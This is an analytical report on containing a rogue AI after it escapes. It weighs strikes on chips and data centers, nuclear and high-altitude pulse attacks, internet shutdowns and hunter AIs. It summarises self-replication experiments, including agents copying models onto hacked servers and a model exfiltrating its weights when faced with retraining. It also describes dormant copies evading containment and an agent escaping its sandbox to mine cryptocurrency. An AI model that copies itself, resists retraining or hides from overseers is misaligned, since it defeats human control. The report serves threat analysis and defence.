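Destroying chip factories would barely affect a rogue AI at first, because the chips already installed would keep working. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody made replacements, 59% would still be running after five years, and it would take almost 22 years for that share to fall to 10%.

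There would also be little reason to bomb the fabs. The model assumes a government that wants to rebuild, but the fabs' owners and their governments would presumably want to keep new chips away from a rogue AI. They could close the fabs themselves for as long as necessary. Bombing would make sense only if the AI had gained control of the fabs or the people who run them.

Destroying installed chips would have a more immediate effect than destroying chip factories, because it limits how many copies of the AI can run and how fast they work. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. If a rogue AI controlled 1% of that capacity, equivalent to 200,000 H100s, and each copy needed 20, it could run 10,000 copies. A strike that destroyed 90% of its chips would leave it able to run 1,000 copies at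 the same speed. Work that used to take a day would then take ten days, provided the copies could divide it evenly.

If the AI is attacking thousands of computer networks at once, a slowdown like that could give defenders time to repair the damage and find its remaining copies. But like strikes on the largest campuses, it might not stop an AI that needs little compute.

Losing chips would also make it harder for the AI to improve. Becoming much more capable would require experiments and further training, which take far more compute than running a few copies. The delays in the model therefore do apply to a rogue AI's efforts to improve itself. A strike might hold it near its current level for a while, which would help if people can still fight it at that level.

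But the number of copies could recover faster than the number of chips. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If that pace continued, that capacity would recover from a 90% loss in about 5 months instead of 8. This assumes that people kept making and installing chips and that the AI could regain its former share.

Better software could also help a rogue AI make up for lost chips. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. An AI that could match even the slowest of those rates on its own would make up for losing nine-tenths of its chips in about a year. That would be difficult, though, because developers get part of those savings from newer chips and from training new models.

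The general shortage of chips helps the defenders. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Few good chips are likely to sit idle, and a strike would leave even fewer. A rogue AI that wanted more chips would usually have to take them from someone who was already using them and might notice.

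## Nuclear weapons and electromagnetic pulse

Conventional bombs may not reach a data center built deep underground, and no country could hit thousands of sites with them in an hour. Nuclear weapons seem to solve both problems. A government could destroy a particular site with a warhead's blast and heat, or it could set off warheads high above the ground. Each high-altitude explosion gives off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics over a wide area.

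### Nuclear strikes on particular sites

A nuclear weapon adds little to what conventional weapons can do against an ordinary data center. Explosive drones have shut down buildings belonging to Amazon and Yandex. A nuclear warhead would be more certain to destroy the drives that hold an AI's weights, but it would not destroy a copy stored elsewhere.

The argument for using nuclear weapons is stronger for buried sites. In June 2025 the United States dropped 14 of its largest conventional penetrating bombs on Iranian nuclear facilities, and officials and intelligence analysts disagreed about how much damage the bombs had done. A 2005 study by the US National Research Council concluded that conventional weapons cannot reach many important targets deep underground. A nuclear warhead that burrows a few meters into the ground before exploding sends much more of its energy downward, so it can damage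 a buried target as much as a surface explosion 15 to 25 times as powerful.

Few AI data centers today would require such a weapon, though the UAE's interest in underground sites suggests this could change. Even a buried data center has to bring in electricity and get rid of heat, so cutting its connections at the surface may stop it without destroying the chips.

Nuclear weapons could also destroy many sites at once. In the earlier example of 30 campuses, conventional strikes had about a 4% chance of destroying them all. If nuclear warheads raised the chance of success at each site from 90% to 99%, the chance of destroying all 30 would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. A second round of conventional strikes with the same independent odds would also raise the chance at each site to 99%, so the main advantage of nuclear weapons is speed. A long-range missile can travel between continents in about half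 an hour.

A nuclear strike on a data center could kill an enormous number of people. Many data centers are close to the cities they serve, and a 100-kiloton warhead, a common size in modern arsenals, would wreck most houses within about three kilometers if it exploded in the air. The National Research Council estimated that a nuclear attack on a buried target in or near a city would kill or injure anywhere from thousands of people to more than a million, depending mainly on the size of the weapon.

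Fallout is worst for buried targets, which are also the ones that best justify a nuclear weapon. An explosion at or just below the surface sucks up earth, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind. Exploding the warhead higher up would avoid most of this fallout, but the shock would not reach a buried hall.

The effects on the climate depend on what burns. Soot from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests, and a 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to dim the sun this much. Thirty warheads on campuses in open country would start much smaller fires, so the main danger to the climate is the wider war they might set off.

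A nuclear strike on a rogue AI could start a war, because the strike would be tempting mainly when the AI was running in another country that could not or would not switch it off. If that country had nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk a nuclear war to destroy a few buildings.

A preventive nuclear strike on a human project would cause the same harm and be even harder to justify, since no rogue AI would exist yet.

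### How the pulse works

A HEMP does no direct harm to people on the ground because the blast and radiation stay high in the atmosphere or in space, and only the electromagnetic signal reaches them. The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) divides the signal into three components, E1, E2 and E3, which arrive in that order.

E1 begins with gamma rays, which carry about a thousandth of the bomb's energy. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains how these rays produce the pulse. At altitudes of about 20 to 40 kilometers, the rays knock electrons loose from air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths in the same direction, and the moving electrons form a current that gives off radio waves, as the current in a transmitting antenna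 does. The gamma rays and the radio waves travel down together at the speed of light, so each layer of air strengthens the same pulse. The pulse peaks within a few nanoseconds and lasts about a microsecond.

On the ground, any piece of metal can act as a receiving antenna. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit that does research for electricity companies, the E1 pulse can strike equipment directly or create a surge in a cable that leads into it. A surge may only disrupt a computer until it is restarted, or it may permanently burn out a component.

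E2 resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019) gives its strength as 100 volts per meter, one five-hundredth of E1's peak, and reports that EPRI found no threat from it to high-voltage equipment.

E3 is much weaker still but lasts far longer, up to minutes. The explosion causes it by distorting the Earth's magnetic field, as a severe solar storm does. EPRI's final analysis used a field of 35 volts per *kilometer*. In that field, a ten-meter cable in a data center would pick up about a third of a volt, which is harmless, but a 100-kilometer power line would pick up 3,500 volts. This drives an almost steady current through transformers designed for alternating current at 50 or 60 cycles a second. The transformers can overheat, and the grid's voltage can collapse.

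So E1 is the threat to computers, and E3 is mainly a threat to the power grid.

### Vermeer's numbers

Vermeer examined HEMP for RAND as a way to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer told Vox that people put forward such "wild options" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved, and therefore looked for the conditions under which HEMP could make sense. In the analysis, E1 destroys electronics and E3 is mostly collateral damage, although Vermeer suggests that later work might consider using E3 deliberately to cut off an AI's power.

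The starting point is a peak E1 field of 50,000 volts per meter. Bigger bombs do not help much, because above a certain size the peak levels off at around this strength. For a short wire, the voltage is roughly the field multiplied by the wire's length, so one centimeter of wire picks up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

Computer circuits normally run on a few volts, so 500 volts could destroy them. But buildings weaken the field. Vermeer cites an estimate from CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) that a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount.

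Most places would also receive much less than the peak. Savage and colleagues calculated an example in which the average over the whole exposed area was about 10% of the peak. The table combines these two reductions, using the same rough multiplication.

| Location | Field (V/m) | Voltage on 1 cm of wire | Voltage on 10 cm of wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, at the peak | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
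| In a metal-clad building, at the peak | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Outdoors, average field | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| In a metal-clad building, average field | 500 | 5 | 50 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 100. An attacker would therefore have to put the strongest part of the pulse over indoor equipment to be reasonably sure of damaging it.

A single detonation can expose more than a million square kilometers to the pulse, but Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, an area the size of Iceland. Detonating the weapon at a higher altitude exposes more ground to a weaker field. Vermeer concludes that covering the contiguous United States with strong fields would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Dividing the area of the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometers, by 100,000 gives 80, which is within that range.

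For a worldwide attack, Vermeer supposes that strong fields have to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometers:

0.10 × 150,000,000 km² = 15,000,000 km²

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

The figure of 150 is a minimum because it assumes that the strong fields cover the surface without overlapping. Circles have to overlap to cover a surface completely, and even the best arrangement takes about 21% more of them, or about 181. The strong zone is closer to a crescent than a circle, so the real number would probably be higher.

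The detonations also could not all happen at once. Each one ionizes the air, and Vermeer notes that the air needs an unknown amount of time to recover before another pulse can form properly. An AI that survived the first detonations might use that time to protect itself.

### Would the hardware fail?

Vermeer argues that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse could be viable only if four assumptions hold. The first is that a pulse near peak strength would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on the ground. The only direct evidence comes from high-altitude nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962.

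In the American test Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton weapon exploded 400 kilometers above the Pacific, about 1,400 kilometers from Hawaii. Burglar alarms and air raid sirens went off there, and a microwave telephone link failed. The best-known damage was to streetlights. *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989) reports that about 30 strings of lights failed, or roughly 1% of the streetlights on the island of Oahu. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. Small protective discs failed, but the bulbs were unharmed.

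Vittitoe calculated that the pulse barely reached the voltage at which the discs break down. Savage and colleagues cite an estimate that the current in the failed strings was 140 amps, ten times what they could withstand. If that estimate is right, it is hard to explain why so few strings failed. Experts have thus reached very different views of how far the pulse exceeded the threshold for damage, even though this is one of the most studied cases of HEMP damage.

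Starfish probably did less damage than a pulse could do today, because Hawaii was near the edge of the exposed area and its equipment in 1962 was much sturdier than modern electronics. The Soviet tests took place over land and did more damage. Savage and colleagues list broken power-line insulators, the failure of a buried communication line more than 600 kilometers away, and diesel generators that stopped working. The generator failures matter most here because data centers rely on generators when the grid fails.

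Savage and colleagues report that in laboratory tests, pulses sent into modern equipment such as computers and industrial controllers typically caused damage at several thousand volts. Some devices failed below 1,000 volts, while others survived the strongest pulses, usually about 5,000 volts. Savage and colleagues also calculated that E1 would put an average of 2,000 to 6,000 volts on a 100-meter overhead power line, depending on the height of the explosion. That is close to the level where damage begins, so small differences in wiring or protection could decide whether a device survives.

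EPRI's tests, which Horton summarizes, suggest that surges carried by cables matter more than direct exposure to the pulse. The digital relays that protect the grid withstood direct exposure better than expected, but the surges on cables were stronger than expected, and equipment failed at lower voltages than expected. The best control building tested, a metal box closed on all six sides, protected its relays adequately.

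A large data center has much in common with that building. Its chips sit in metal cabinets, often inside a metal-clad or concrete shell, and many of its data links are optical fibers, which carry no surge if they contain no metal. Its power supply and cooling controls are more exposed because they connect to long cables. A pulse might therefore shut down the power or cooling but leave most of the chips intact. That could stop the AI for a while, but someone could replace the damaged parts and restart it.

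Stored copies of the weights would be even harder to destroy. Equipment is less vulnerable when it is switched off, and small objects pick up little energy. Savage and colleagues consider a wristwatch much too small for a HEMP to affect. An unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would very likely survive too.

Vermeer concludes that nobody can settle the first assumption without setting off a real HEMP. US agencies instead assess civilian infrastructure against standard pulses, such as those Brouillette (2021) recommended as energy secretary in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks*. Standard pulses make tests comparable, but they cannot show how equipment across a whole country would behave at once.

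### Are there enough weapons?

The second assumption is that enough suitable weapons are available, with missiles that can carry them to the right places. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, about 1,700 of them deployed, so 150 detonations are possible in theory. Covering all the world's land with strong fields would take at least 1,500, nearly the whole deployed force.

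Warheads built to destroy targets on the ground may not be suited to producing an electromagnetic pulse, and Vermeer lists suitable designs as one of the requirements. A government would also have to keep enough weapons in reserve to deter other nuclear states, some of which it would have just attacked.

Vermeer thinks the supply would be enough for a limited set of targets, such as all of one nation's data centers. This is probably the easiest of the four assumptions to meet, as long as the attacker knows where the AI is.

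### Would it hurt the AI more than people?

The third assumption is that a HEMP attack would do more to stop the AI from reaching its goals than to stop people from surviving and fighting back.

Experts disagree about how badly people would suffer. EPRI (2019) spent three years studying how a HEMP would affect the US transmission system, which carries high-voltage electricity over long distances. It found that E1 and E3 together could cause a regional blackout but would not bring down the national grid, and that damage to large transformers would be minimal. Power Magazine reported that this contradicted long-standing warnings that a HEMP could black out the whole country for months or years.

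The finding is less reassuring for Vermeer's scenario than it sounds. EPRI modeled one one-megaton explosion at a time, over 11 different locations, whereas a plan to cover the United States with strong fields would use 50 to 100. EPRI also expects normal recovery times only if utilities have installed protection against E1. The study left out power stations, water systems and communications, although Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a HEMP "would hit everything".

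Some critics think EPRI was too optimistic even about one explosion. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that policymakers who relied on the study would leave the grid without effective protection. Utilities helped fund EPRI's work and would have to pay for much of that protection, which is a reason for some caution about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* finds broad agreement that HEMP attacks may endanger the grid, but no agreement on how serious the risk is.

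A high-altitude nuclear explosion would also damage satellites. The Starfish Prime nuclear test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency says the test caused long-lived radiation in space. Well over 10,000 working satellites are in orbit now, and people would need many of them for communication and navigation after an attack that had damaged networks on the ground.

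An AI might cope with the destruction better than people would. Suppose a HEMP attack disabled 90% of electronics. An AI could keep operating with a tenth of its copies, but a city that lost 90% of its pumps, hospital equipment and delivery systems could not keep most of its people alive for long. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover while people were left without the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it.

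The comparison is more favorable if the AI still depends on people to run power stations and replace broken parts, because a collapse of human industry would harm it too. But the AI Vermeer considers can keep running without human maintenance.

A government could reduce the harm to people by protecting the grid before an electromagnetic pulse attack, but a protected grid would also keep supplying the AI with power.

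### How other nuclear states would read it

The fourth assumption, which may be the hardest to meet, is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate on a massive scale. To disable an AI that had spread worldwide, the United States would have to detonate nuclear weapons above other countries and cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer writes that without communication and believable signals of intent, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike.

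Official policies make a violent response plausible. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to a ballistic missile launch against its territory or any nuclear attack on it. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to even a non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure or warning systems, so American leaders would be asking others to tolerate something they had said they might not tolerate themselves.

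A single rocket has already caused a false alarm. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched one to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews took it for a possible missile from an American submarine. One fear was that it carried a warhead meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

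An American president could try to explain a HEMP attack to foreign leaders in advance, but they would have to believe, perhaps within minutes, that the missiles approaching them were meant to disable a rogue AI. The warning might also reach the AI. If foreign governments believed the warning, they could probably shut down their own data centers and power grids, which would remove much of the reason for the attack.

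Limiting the attack to one country's territory would not entirely solve this, because the pulse reaches everywhere within sight of the explosion. Savage and colleagues calculate that a burst 500 kilometers up would expose everything within about 2,400 kilometers, including neighboring countries that had nothing to do with the AI.

### The case for keeping the option

The best argument for HEMP is that few other measures, if any, would let one country act so quickly over so large an area. The government would not need the consent of thousands of companies, or to know which building held the AI, because the pulse affects everything beneath it. It might work against factories and robots under the AI's control as well as its computers. Vermeer considers HEMP a possible "absolute last resort" if shutting down the internet and sending other AI systems to hunt the rogue one had both failed. If the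 alternative were extinction, even a small chance of success could justify terrible damage.

But meeting some of the four assumptions makes others harder to meet. Stronger fields over a larger area would make the hardware more likely to fail. They would also require more warheads, do more harm to people and look more like the start of a nuclear war. A smaller attack would reduce those problems but leave more of the AI running.

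Vermeer concludes that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) "may not be a viable technical option" against a rogue AI. A government that knew where the system was running would usually do better to cut the power to that data center or region. If it did not know, the HEMP would have to cover so much land that all four assumptions would be extremely unlikely to hold.

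## Copies on other machines, and attempts to cut the network

If a rogue AI copied itself, a government could lose track of it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that an agent with access to a computer's files could make a perfect copy of the file that holds its weights and start a new instance. Bombing the original data center would then leave another copy, which would be just as capable if it had enough chips to run on. This spread of copies over many machines and places is called dispersal, and it is the main reason to doubt that a strike would work after an escape.

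Copies of open-weight models are already on computers all over the world, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. No strike could destroy them all. The developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights private, so copies of those models could spread only after the model escaped or someone stole the weights.

### Where a copy can run

A copy stored on a drive does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto suitable chips, and it needs those chips for as long as it runs. Commercially available chips are enough. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the largest model that had to run on a captured server was an open-weight Qwen model with 122 billion weights. Its file takes up about 119 gigabytes, and it runs on two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A Qwen model with 27 billion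 weights runs on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour.

The leading companies don't publish the size of their best models, so this example assumes a model with 1.5 trillion weights of one byte each. The file is 1.5 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. To run at a useful speed, though, the model needs all its weights in the chips' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so the weights alone fill 19 chips, and those chips need fast links between them. With cooling, they would draw roughly 25 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes, which would be conspicuous in a garage but not in a data center.

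The same file would fit on the drive of a good home computer, but not in its memory. The computer would have to read the weights from the drive again and again, roughly once for each word the model wrote. At perhaps 7 gigabytes a second, each pass through the file would take three and a half minutes. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one word. If that fraction were a tenth, a 1,000-word plan would take about six hours to write.

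A strong model can be hidden as a file almost anywhere, but it can run quickly only where someone has installed a lot of AI hardware. A weak model can run in far more places.

### Can models copy themselves?

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control would acquire money and computers, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive obstacle to this happening on a large scale, but the models of the time could not complete every step.

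Developers have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and removed it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of the steps involved in copying themselves to other machines. Their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

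Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence at once. They told an AI agent to break into a server they had deliberately made vulnerable, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model there. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Released | Successes / attempts | Success rate |
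|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | not given | 16 / 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, so the 81% does not mean that Claude can usually escape. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and its success rate drops to 15% if those refusals count as failures.

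In a further test, the small Qwen model started on a machine in Canada with a single instruction and copied itself to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India. Each new copy attacked the next server without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the agent knew where to look. On the real internet, it would first have to find reachable, vulnerable machines with the right chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic, though one, Casanova-Mazet, called the trajectory "genuinely new".

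The supply of suitable, badly defended servers would limit a rogue AI's spread more than the speed of copying. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten hours and more than a million in twenty. Far fewer than a million such servers exist, so growth would stall long before that.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they relied on stopped them. The new worm used an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of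 them, or 62%. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

The worm's model fits on one graphics chip. Captured machines that had such a chip ran the model, and weaker machines sent their queries to those. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine controlled the worm, so removing any one would not have stopped it. But the weaker machines depended on the stronger ones, so disconnecting every captured machine with a graphics chip would have left the rest without a model to direct them.

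*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such a worm might keep running after its origin was gone, but that defenders could still block its spread with ordinary security measures such as dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen passwords and fixing flaws.

A rogue AI would be hardest to bomb if it could run without a data center. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models,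 starting with the open model GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence, although Deccan Chronicle notes in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the tests left out some security steps.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices running such a system to double within days. If it doubled every three days, the system would spread from one device to 1,000 in a month and to a million in two months. Defenders would have time to respond, but they would have no central point to shut off, and no air force could attack ovens in a million kitchens. A model small enough to run on an oven is also much weaker than the systems that might justify a strike.

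All these experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. It is less clear whether one would do it unprompted. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took the chance to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the comparison group the figure was 0.5%. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent that, according to scientists linked to Alibaba, broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Taking computing power in this way is one part of what METR feared. A person could also release a self-copying model on purpose, in which case it would hardly matter whether the model was inclined to copy itself unprompted.

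### The early window

A strike is most likely to succeed soon after an AI escapes, a period Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". The AI is already very capable then, but it has no backup sites yet and still depends on computers and network links that people can identify.

The faster the number of sites grows, the less time a government has to disable them all. Suppose the number doubles every day and the government has an independent 90% chance of finding and disabling each site. On the first day there is one site, so the chance of complete success is 90%. Three days later there are 8 sites and the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Five days after the first, there are 32 sites and the chance is 3%.

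Those numbers are invented, but the real ones could easily be worse. Copying the 1.5-terabyte file over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over three hours. Air and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's figure that businesses take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If a rogue AI went undetected for that long, the window for stopping it might already have closed.

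After its file has been moved, a strong model still needs about 20 linked chips to run on, and few such sets sit idle. Fortunately, there will probably be more time to stop a system that needs a lot of hardware, which is also likely to be the more dangerous kind.

Files that had already left the site would survive a strike within the window, but they would matter only if the AI, or someone helping it, could run them elsewhere.

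### How strong would a dispersed AI be?

The best-known argument that a rogue AI would be strong is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. The computing power needed to train a human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up their own computers in places where people could not easily switch them off.

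Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would need the hardware that trained the system, and a training cluster is about the easiest target a strike could have. After losing it, the AI would have to run on whatever hardware it had stolen, rented or bought elsewhere. If that came to 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, a model that needed 20 chips could run 400 copies. Each copy might handle many tasks at once, so together they could still be a formidable group of hackers, but they would be far too few to form a rival population.

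A dispersed AI would also leave traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning among the signs of a model copying itself, though they add that AI companies move large files and start new servers every day. Researchers have done little to test how well an AI could hide, and Guan and colleagues deliberately built their worm without a way to hide.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. They think no defense is perfect, but that each layer takes the attacker time and computing power to get past and raises the chance that someone notices. They also doubt that an AI could count on talking people into helping it, since persuasion can fail and a failed attempt may expose it. This is a hypothesis about systems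 that nobody has built, but it counters the assumption that a clever enough AI could hide anywhere without effort or risk of detection.

Spreading across many machines makes an AI harder to destroy but usually weaker. The worrying case is a system that runs on a few large sites and keeps spare copies elsewhere. A strike on the large sites might reduce it from a global danger to a minor, hidden one, but only for as long as people kept the surviving copies away from large amounts of compute.

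Shutting down copies on other machines depends on knowing where the chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that control may become impossible once a model has spread, and recommends that countries start tracking AI hardware soon. Tracking chip shipments requires no new technology, but chips that report their own location and ways to monitor home computers do not yet exist even as working prototypes.

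### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the network would stop copies from spreading further and coordinating. Vermeer examined three ways the United States could do this at short notice.

One way to cut the network would be to disrupt its routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, connects the rest. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, no official list of them exists, and monitoring systems would probably start to reverse the change automatically. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks. The US government might still be able to cut the country off from the rest of the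 world by ordering American providers to withdraw their announcements.

The domain name system looks easier to control. It translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. The 13 root servers at the top of the system have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, but only 12 organizations run them. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Even if all 12 agreed to shut them down, most names would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep records of recent lookups. After that, people would struggle to reach anything. An AI could store the numerical addresses, and Vermeer doubts that losing the names would slow it much. Of the three methods, this one seems the most likely to hurt people more than the AI.

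The third way is to disconnect the physical links. Networks connect to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, of which the Internet Society counts more than 1,500. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. But a complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites, domestic lines and the private networks of large technology companies would remain. Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

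A partial shutdown could still help, because it would delay large transfers the most. If the AI's connection fell from one gigabit a second to ten megabits, copying the 1.5-terabyte file would take two weeks instead of three hours. A model small enough for household devices, with a file of 9 gigabytes, would still take only two hours to copy. Short messages between existing copies would hardly slow down. So a partial shutdown might contain a strong model that had not spread far, but it would do little to stop copies already running from working together.

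Shutting down the internet would do very serious harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and armed forces all depend on it, as would most of the people trying to fight the AI. Smaller cuts, such as isolating one company or one cloud region, do much less harm and are a better first move while the AI is still in a few known places.

Vermeer's main reservation about all three methods is that each would at best "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

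### Copies that restart

Gruetzemacher warns that when containment ends, some surviving copies might restart simply because someone restored power to the machines they had been running on. A system that expected a shutdown could also leave dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices, set to restart once conditions returned to normal. They would run very slowly at first, as any strong model does on a home computer.

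Because dormant copies of the AI could survive on other machines, observers would have no sure way to tell whether a strike had succeeded. If the AI went silent after a bombing, it might be gone or it might be waiting. Meanwhile, pressure to restore the network would grow every day.

Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers could restart in a safe mode that lets engineers check each machine before it rejoins the network. The only sure remedy is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. A country could restore power but keep its networks and consumer devices disconnected, or it could replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

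### Using AI against the copies

Since people could not search millions of machines by hand, Vermeer considers two kinds of AI that might help. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI could not use it. They would not need to find the rogue AI to hinder it. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The vermin and the hunter would both have to break into computers and adapt as the rogue AI fought back, which makes them dangerous too. Vermeer would ideally build an off switch into the vermin, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it. The hunter has a more serious problem, because it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and its makers might then be unable to control it either. But it could have whole data centers to run on while the rogue AI struggled to find chips. Vermeer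 thinks that advantage might be enough. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than HEMP or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative.

The worm experiment gives a very rough idea of what a hunter would have to achieve. Suppose the hunter was as good at getting into machines as that worm and could clear 62% of the infected ones each week. The rogue AI would gain ground only if the remaining 38% multiplied by more than 2.6 in a week, which means doubling in less than about five days. Copies spreading slowly across household devices might not manage that, but copies that doubled every few hours would outpace the hunter until they ran out of machines. The hunter would clear more machines if owners let it in, and fewer if the rogue AI had fixed the security flaws it used to get in.

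Gruetzemacher would use hunter programs mainly after containment, because they can't immediately cut off an AI's power or hardware. Vermeer suggests sending them out first, then shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading again. Both orders present a conflict, because hunters need a working network to reach their targets and data centers to run on, and a government that bombed data centers and cut cables would destroy much of what its hunters need.

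Guan and colleagues propose a safer use of the same ability, adapting their worm to find and fix security flaws. Owners could run such a program on their own machines long before any emergency, and each flaw it fixed would leave a rogue AI with one fewer way to spread.

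## Recognizing the threat and getting a strike order through

After an AI escapes, a government may have only days before the AI has copied itself beyond the reach of a strike. Detecting the AI, deciding on a strike and passing on the order could take most of that time. The AI could therefore avoid being bombed by delaying or confusing the people responsible for those steps.

### Would there be a warning?

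Intelligence agencies watch for enemy attacks by listing warning signs in advance and then looking for documented cases of them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They list seven signs. An AI might scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), manipulate people, deceive them, resist shutdown or acquire resources without permission. It might also pursue a goal that worked in training but does harm in a new situation, or drift away from its intended behavior over time.

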